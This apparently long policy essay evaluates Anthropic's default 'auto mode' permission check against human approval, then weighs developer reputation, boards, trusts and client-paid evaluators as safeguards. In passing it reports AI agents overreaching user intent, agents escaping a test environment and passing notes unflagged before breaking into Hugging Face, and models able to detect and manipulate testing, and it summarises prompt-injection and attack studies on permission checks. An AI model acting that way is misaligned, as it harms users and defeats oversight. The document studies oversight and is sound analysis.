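Anthropic disclosed that the check had missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It said the check was a big improvement for people who had been skipping approvals altogether, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. The company also said auto mode did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

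Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. By September 28 it was the default in new versions of Claude Code generally, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

Anthropic's advice changed much less than the default did. In August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as the best setting for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users can switch back at any time, but those who never look at the settings now get the automated check, even for work that Anthropic thinks a person should review.

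### The test with 1,053 paid testers

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), to pass, auto mode had to be at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

To measure what such users do, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not why. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if they approved it. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The full results can be derived from the figures Anthropic published.

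| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be chance. Keeping these testers as a second check would have achieved very little. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

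A check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on this test, so how often auto mode blocks harmless actions also matters. In March it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so its score did not come from blocking most actions.

The testers may not have behaved as real users would, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people check an agent depends partly on how important the task is and what an action could do. Someone whose own customer database is at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. To match auto mode, real users would have to catch about six and a half times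 as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Some people surely do, but it would be surprising if the average user did.

Approval fatigue was probably part of the reason the testers did poorly, since they refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from other work, not cared about the outcome, or not understood the prompt. If they didn't understand it, a better prompt might have helped.

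### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve that share. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99 per cent of the requests it receives, and that figure alone doesn't show that it is failing to check them.

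Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that people click approve out of habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports their survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

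Many users had stopped reviewing actions before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all approvals, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically. For these users, auto mode may well mean more oversight, because Claude's actions often went unreviewed before.

### Harm in real sessions

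Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

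These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the share flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones. The manual sessions would then include 63 with serious harm and the automatic ones 72, so auto mode would look safer in Anthropic's comparison while causing more harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 of each, the totals would be 63 and 24, and the comparison would accurately show how much safer auto mode is.

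Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves, so those who followed the advice would have used manual approval where mistakes could do the most harm. Manual sessions could therefore have led to more serious harm even if human review worked well. But auto mode lets an agent run for longer, which gives it more chances to do damage in one session, so self-selection may not favour auto mode overall.

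A grading model that resembles the automated check might miss the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The result would have been more convincing if people had graded a sample of the sessions without knowing which mode was used. Anthropic's examples for its severity scale are also all losses to the customer, such as leaked source code, although a developer's conflict of interest is strongest when the harm falls on someone else.

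Alongside the safety results, Anthropic's announcement includes the commercial claim that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. Here too, people who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users, and extra code does not necessarily become finished software. Anthropic also says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the computing that the check uses, which removed one reason to turn it off.

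According to Anthropic, the safer choice also got more work out of its agents. That can be true, and it doesn't count against the choice. Automatic brakes, for example, make trains both safer and faster. But we can't tell from this decision whether the company would choose safety if safety reduced its sales.

### Better human review

Anthropic compared auto mode with the approval prompts it already had. It did not report a comparison with an improved version of human review.

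Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give some idea of what such a comparison might find. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled emails, documents and purchases. The volunteers approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, but 24.2 per cent when the prompt repeated the user's original instructions and explained what the action would lead to. With the more detailed prompt, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent.

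People refused about 76 per cent of unsafe requests when the prompt was good and 45 per cent when it was ordinary. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because half the requests in this study were unsafe, which soon gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Also, only 20 people used each version of the prompt.

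With better review, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few programmers would accept that, and a developer that imposed it would probably lose customers.

It might be more practical to ask users for approval less often, and about bigger decisions. Anthropic's data offer some support for this, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading it. A company that did not stand to gain from reducing human review might have tested auto mode against a system that asked people to approve only the few decisions they take seriously.

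### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations. In a two-week pilot, one of them, Apollo Research, produced artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response. The share of attacks auto mode missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret until the end, so the improvement wasn't just the result of tailoring auto mode to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

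Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Codex's automated reviewer switched on.

The test is good evidence that Claude models resist these attacks, but poor evidence for dropping human approval by default. Only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger measured difference, because 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same model without it. No people took part in the test, so it can't show that auto mode is safer than human approval. Anthropic discloses that OpenAI updated its reviewer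 after the test, which could change the result.

Independent researchers have been less reassuring. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in April that auto mode missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this to a different workload from Anthropic's. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the automated checks in three coding agents approved more than half of out-of-scope actions, though most of these actions broke rules the user had never stated. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes successful attacks by an independent researcher in August, in a very small number of trials. None of this establishes that people would have done better in the same situations.

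No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between people and auto mode. The nearest study is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task. People who approved every action themselves blocked about 6 percentage points more of these seven than people with an automated reviewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan's automated reviewer also passed risky actions to the user, so the setup differed from Anthropic's.

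### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers report that sessions using the feature stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. The automatic reviewer correctly refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. The researchers warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and that they found ways to mislead it in tests.

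OpenAI published no comparison with human reviewers, so outsiders have less evidence for judging its decision than they have for Anthropic's. OpenAI also seems to have been slower to change the default. In June, Codex still sent approval requests to a person unless the user chose otherwise, according to *The End of Code Review?* (2026).

### Who chose the comparison

Anthropic published sample sizes, results and a description of its methods rather than simply assuring users that the new default was safe, so outsiders can see that the sessions had been flagged and that the testers had nothing at stake. Its employees also use auto mode by default, which exposes the company to some of the same risks. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe,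 but he wants "more independent confirmation" of the claims about prompt injection.

The company also chose the question, the comparison and the pass mark. It compared auto mode with users who approved actions out of habit, which is an easy baseline to beat. Many users were doing this, so the comparison was a reasonable way to decide whether auto mode would help them. It can't show that auto mode is justified for a careful user, or that the new default is the safest practical arrangement.

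On the narrower question, Anthropic was probably right. The experiment would have to be wrong by a very large margin for users who approve out of habit to catch obviously dangerous commands better than auto mode does. The case for the October extension is weaker because the published data, as Anthropic notes, are specifically about Claude Code. People who use the other apps may do different work and know less about what an agent's action could break.

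Anthropic is best placed to test this because it controls the default. It could start a random half of new users in each mode and publish the rate of serious harm across all their sessions, which would remove the problems of flagging and self-selection. Anthropic left its Enterprise customers on manual approval for some weeks after August 14 so that their administrators could review the change. That would weaken any objection that it shouldn't leave people in a mode it considers more dangerous.

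## Reputation, expertise and internal checks as safeguards

Anthropic is better placed than any outsider to test its own default setting, and developers have a similar advantage in most decisions about agents. They have the internal records, the unreleased models and the people who built them. They can also act fast. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment again, and it paused training for the second time in three months. A regulator would probably have needed longer to work out what had happened. A developer also has more to lose from a visible disaster than an official who approved the agent does.

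But developers don't always know what their systems are doing. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag this. Expertise also doesn't make developers honest about what they find. The case for leaving the decision with them therefore depends heavily on what they would lose by misleading people.

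### How reputation can keep a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. If the quality is worse than promised, every buyer finds out and nobody trusts the firm again.

Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of *h* every year, while a firm that cheats earns *c* for one year and then nothing. If the interest rate is *r*, the firm stays honest when

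*h* / *r* > *c* / (1 + *r*)

The left side is the present value of all future honest profits, and the right side is the present value of one year of cheating. With an honest profit of $1 billion a year and an interest rate of 10 per cent, honesty is worth $10 billion. Cheating pays only if it brings in more than $11 billion in that one year.

Reputation deters cheating only if the firm has a profit to lose. If competition pushes prices down to cost, *h* is zero and the firm always cheats, so Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay somewhat more than cost to get reliable quality. A price war between AI developers could therefore make their promises less credible. Spending on a brand makes a firm's promises more credible, because the firm can't recover that money if customers leave. The model assumes that managers place no value on honesty itself, which is probably too pessimistic.

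### Slow discovery, races and very large harms

Cheating is rarely discovered as quickly as in the model. If a cheating firm has a chance *q* of being caught each year and earns *c* a year until then, cheating is worth *c* / (*r* + *q*). The *c* needed to make cheating worthwhile for the same firm falls quickly as discovery becomes less likely.

| Chance of discovery each year | Yearly profit above which cheating pays |
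|---|---|
| 100% | $11 billion |
| 50% | $6 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 2% | $1.2 billion |

A race makes future profits less valuable to a developer. If the developer also has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its market to a rival, however it behaves, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, cheating pays once the developer can earn about $1.2 billion a year by doing it, rather than $2 billion. If cheating reduces the chance of losing the market to 10 per cent, it pays even if the developer earns a quarter less each year than it would honestly.

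Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This safety argument may be right, but it also gives a company that wants to keep selling a respectable reason not to pause.

Reputational damage also can't cost a company more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can save $500 million by skipping a test, at a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it can expect to gain financially by skipping the test.

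The inequality also assumes that a firm knows when it is cheating. Staff who sincerely overrate an agent do not think they are profiting dishonestly, so they see nothing to give up, though fear of embarrassment may still make them test more carefully.

Customers may not always punish safety failures much. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the quarter in which it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. Mowshowitz considers that slow for Anthropic, but blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and a strong rival product. Most customers had probably lost nothing in the break-ins, and disclosing them may have helped to preserve trust. Customers might react very differently to an agent that destroyed their own data.

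### Car makers that certify themselves

US car makers have certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards since Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966. They need no safety approval before selling a vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, buys some new cars from dealers to test them, and can order recalls. Injured people can also sue.

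Under this system, deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966, though seat-belt laws, better roads and action against drunk driving account for much of the drop. Car makers also face stricter oversight than AI developers do, because the government sets the standard cars must meet and anyone can buy a car and crash-test it.

General Motors shows how slowly the later checks can work. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the problem by 2005, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience for customers, not a safety defect. NHTSA twice considered investigating airbag failures in these cars but decided not to. General Motors began recalling them in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The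 company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and stayed in business.

A delay of about nine years is close to the 10 per cent row in the table. Such a delay could happen without anyone planning a fraud, because the engineers' first classification of the problem made later warnings seem less urgent, and the affected cars together covered many millions of miles between fatal crashes.

### Volkswagen and approval before sale

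In the European Union, a national authority must approve a new car model before anyone can sell it. The car maker pays for the tests and chooses which country to apply in, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. Americans are more than twice as likely as people in the EU to die in a road crash, but this doesn't show that approval before sale works better, because Americans also drive more.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how such approval can fail. The United States also requires approval before sale for emissions, though not for crash safety. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and American and European regulators had approved them.

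Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models. Approval before sale had failed to detect the fraud, but the regulators' power to refuse approval helped end it. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and the prospect of such a loss had not stopped the company from cheating for years.

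The weakness was that the test was predictable. This matters for AI because a model might recognise a test without any employee intending it to. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The EU responded to the scandal partly by adding emissions tests on real roads. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to check a sample of its ordinary work, which usually only the developer or its customers can see.

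### Regulators have interests too

Officials may not be neutral, even though they don't earn money from a car or an AI agent. Volkswagen, for example, is a major German employer. In December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for failing to penalise the company. Governments that want to beat another country or attract investment can also press an AI regulator to approve a model.

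Regulators can be too cautious as well. Suppose an agent would bring $10 billion of benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. It is worth releasing on average, because the expected harm is only $2 billion. But the public will blame the official who approved it if the disaster happens, and few people will notice the missed benefits if the official rejects it.

This is a good reason not to give a regulator the whole decision, but a weaker reason not to give it part of the decision, because a cautious official and an eager developer tend to make different mistakes. The developer in the earlier example certifies 95 per cent of trustworthy systems and 70 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Suppose a regulator approves 80 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. If both have to agree and their mistakes are independent, 76 per cent of trustworthy systems and 21 per cent of untrustworthy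 ones get through. Outsiders who initially thought a system was 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy could then be about 94 per cent confident in it once approved, compared with 84 per cent if the developer decided alone.

The drawback of the extra confidence is that 24 per cent of trustworthy systems would stay off the market instead of 5 per cent. The gain in confidence is also smaller if the regulator relies on the developer's account of the system, as the FAA did with MCAS.

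### Who can say no at Anthropic

A company can try to reproduce some of this disagreement internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk reports and on the releases that depend on them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists both as co-founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the flotation price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would reduce each one's personal stake to about $4 billion, though the causes they support would also benefit from a higher share price.

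Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Such rules could have helped Boeing's representatives, who feared retaliation. But the reporting process covers only breaches of the policy, which Anthropic writes itself. An employee who thinks a pass mark is too low can criticise it in internal feedback but cannot report it as a breach.

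Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more unusual check. It has seats for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company, a point Anthropic (2026) emphasised when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. But Popular AI reports that Anthropic, in its filing, explicitly denies the Trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so the Trust can't cancel a release on its own.

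Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewer, so management can't pick a friendly one on its own. However, the review normally comes after the decision. The two executives approve the report before sending it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment.

Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the threshold a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so the company's judgment in a borderline case about research speed can also determine whether an outside review is compulsory.

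The Trust does have a veto in one important case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models pose unavoidable risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Commercial pressure is probably strongest in that situation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who would ensure that the company obtained this approval and how it would settle a disagreement.

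### How independent the Trust is

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Besides Bernanke, its members are a physicist and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank. They may be very good at noticing evasive answers, but they will need outside reviewers to tell them whether technical claims are true.

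A vacant board seat can weaken oversight as much as a weak trustee can. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats before the flotation. Its appointees therefore made up half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders have little power to defend it. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout any lawsuit. Such a stake in Anthropic would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

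As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the public's interests against its shareholders', but this duty adds less protection because its directors have wide discretion in how they balance the two. The company reports on its own progress in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with commentary from the Trust.

### OpenAI's stronger veto

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and removes every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds, a power that Anthropic's Trust lacks. Usually, though, the chief executive or someone else the company designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

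OpenAI's directors also have a clearer duty. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

The people who hold these powers are less clearly separate from the business. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that the foundation owns 26 per cent of the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which required at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, meets that condition. Paul Christiano, who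 joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI's history shows that a formal power may have little effect in practice. Its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dispute was about a breakdown in trust and not about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show that a safety veto would fail. But a committee that blocked a profitable model could face the same pressure from employees and investors.

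### What the flotation changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The new shareholders can't outvote the founders, whose single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Investors therefore can't force a release or a delay by voting.

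Shareholders can sell, however. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so a fall of 1 per cent would cost shareholders $15 billion, nearly as much as a quarter's revenue. This makes reputation a stronger safeguard against failures that people notice, because the share price can fall the same day. It also discourages caution, because investors see a delayed release immediately but never see the accident it prevented.

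Sharma suggests that boards should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch. Anthropic looks able to afford one. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the flotation, so losing a quarter's revenue would have used up only about 13 per cent of it, and a delay wouldn't stop customers from paying for existing models.

Anthropic's longer commitments leave it less room to pause. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic can therefore afford a short pause, but a long one could cost it some of the money it needs to keep up with its rivals. The founders have enough votes to accept that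 loss, but they would have to do so while their employees, many of whom own shares, watched the share price fall.

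## Outside evaluators chosen and paid by the developer

Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees own shares in the company whose models they judge. An outside evaluator can avoid that conflict of interest by owning no shares, but the developer under review often chooses and pays the evaluator, an arrangement called "client-pays". This gives the evaluator its own reason to keep the developer happy.

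### How the conflict reaches the evaluator

The most familiar pressure is the hope of repeat business. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer. Each year, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing the contract if it is lenient and a 40 per cent chance if it is strict. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the contract is worth 1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = $5 million to a lenient evaluator and 1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = $2 million to a strict one. Leniency therefore pays unless the evaluator expects it to cost more than $3 million in lost reputation. The developer doesn't have to threaten evaluators, because they can see whose contracts it renews.

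A developer can also benefit from choosing among evaluators who are all honest. Suppose each evaluator approves 95 per cent of trustworthy systems and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer can consult three of them and publish only a favourable report, an untrustworthy system has about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting one. Outsiders who initially thought a system was 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy should then raise their estimate to 89 per cent when they see an approval, rather than the 95 per cent that would be justified if the developer had consulted only one evaluator.

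An evaluator that accepts no fee still needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. If the developer stops inviting it, the evaluator has little to publish or show its donors. Individual evaluators may also hope to work for the developer, which can affect their judgement even if their organisation has no financial tie to the company.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

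While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A change in the economy doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected Moody's ratings too. The comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate. Investors also have an interest in the ratings, since a bond with a lower rating usually pays them more.

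*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined the accuracy of these ratings. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or bonds, often backed by mortgages, and divides the income into slices. The safest slice is paid first and usually gets the top rating, AAA. Banks wanted that slice as large as possible because it was easy to sell.

Across 916 CDOs, one leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. These adjustments tended to be biggest where the model supported the smallest slice, and the CDOs with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If the agency's analysts had been correcting for something the model missed, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-risk standard for AA, the next rating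 down.

Griffin and Tang had no investor-paid agency for comparison, so their study can't separate the effect of being paid by clients from ordinary overconfidence about housing. But the agency had a fairly strict model and used its discretion mostly in its clients' favor, much as a developer's staff might override an inconvenient test.

### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Texas energy company, and also sold it other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. Early the next year, Andersen partners discussed the possibility of the total reaching $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits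 by nearly $600 million.

Andersen had worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, so it stood to lose far more from a scandal than Enron paid it. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston partners who ran the audit than to the firm as a whole. A firm's reputation may therefore do little to restrain the people who sign the report. An evaluator with many clients could face the same problem if one team's work depends on a single AI developer.

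The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 reduced several of these pressures. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its fee, and the auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting. The lead partner has to change every five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

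Clients still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find many problems. In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right. But AI evaluators have no comparable inspector, so nobody can produce even a rough equivalent of this figure for them.

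### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a different arrangement would work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its environmental regulator required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that changed these arrangements for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

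The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those plants. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technical staff repeated a sample of the readings, often soon after the auditor's visit, to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to hire auditors in the usual way.

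Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass and not merely measuring badly.

An audit like that provides almost no information. If the 7 per cent of plants reported for breaking the limit really did break it, auditors passed 93 plants out of every 100, and only 41 of those complied. A plant that passed therefore had a 44 per cent chance of complying, compared with 41 per cent for plants overall.

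The new arrangement made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. That figure covers several pollutants. If the same reduction held for the particle readings, the number of wrongly approved plants would fall from 52 in 100 to about 10. A plant that passed would then have about an 80 per cent chance of complying.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. A few dishonest or incompetent firms that the experiment happened to exclude therefore can't explain the false reports under the usual system.

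The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. Better audits might not have had this effect if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work, so it can't show which change mattered most. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors could still invent readings without being caught. Checks might also have failed on their own if honest auditors still lost customers. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a central payment pool would fix AI evaluation.

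### METR's terms at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

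METR is more exposed to the other pressures. It acknowledges that several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also disclosed that one of the evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job there. Anthropic believes an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second, because it couldn't do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's cooperation.

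| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Experimental audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | Chance | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR itself, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
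| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, routinely | Independent technical staff | Nobody outside can repeat most of them |

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR was also free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. These terms protect readers by letting them know when something important is missing. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the removed evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

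Anthropic also had a veto over METR's outside review of the August report's section on misalignment, and didn't use it. This is reassuring about that review, but a veto can affect an evaluator who expects the company to use it. A veto also creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials, since the public would see only the reviews that companies didn't block. For a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR negotiated agreements that gave the companies no right to approve its industry-wide report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR considers this an improvement.

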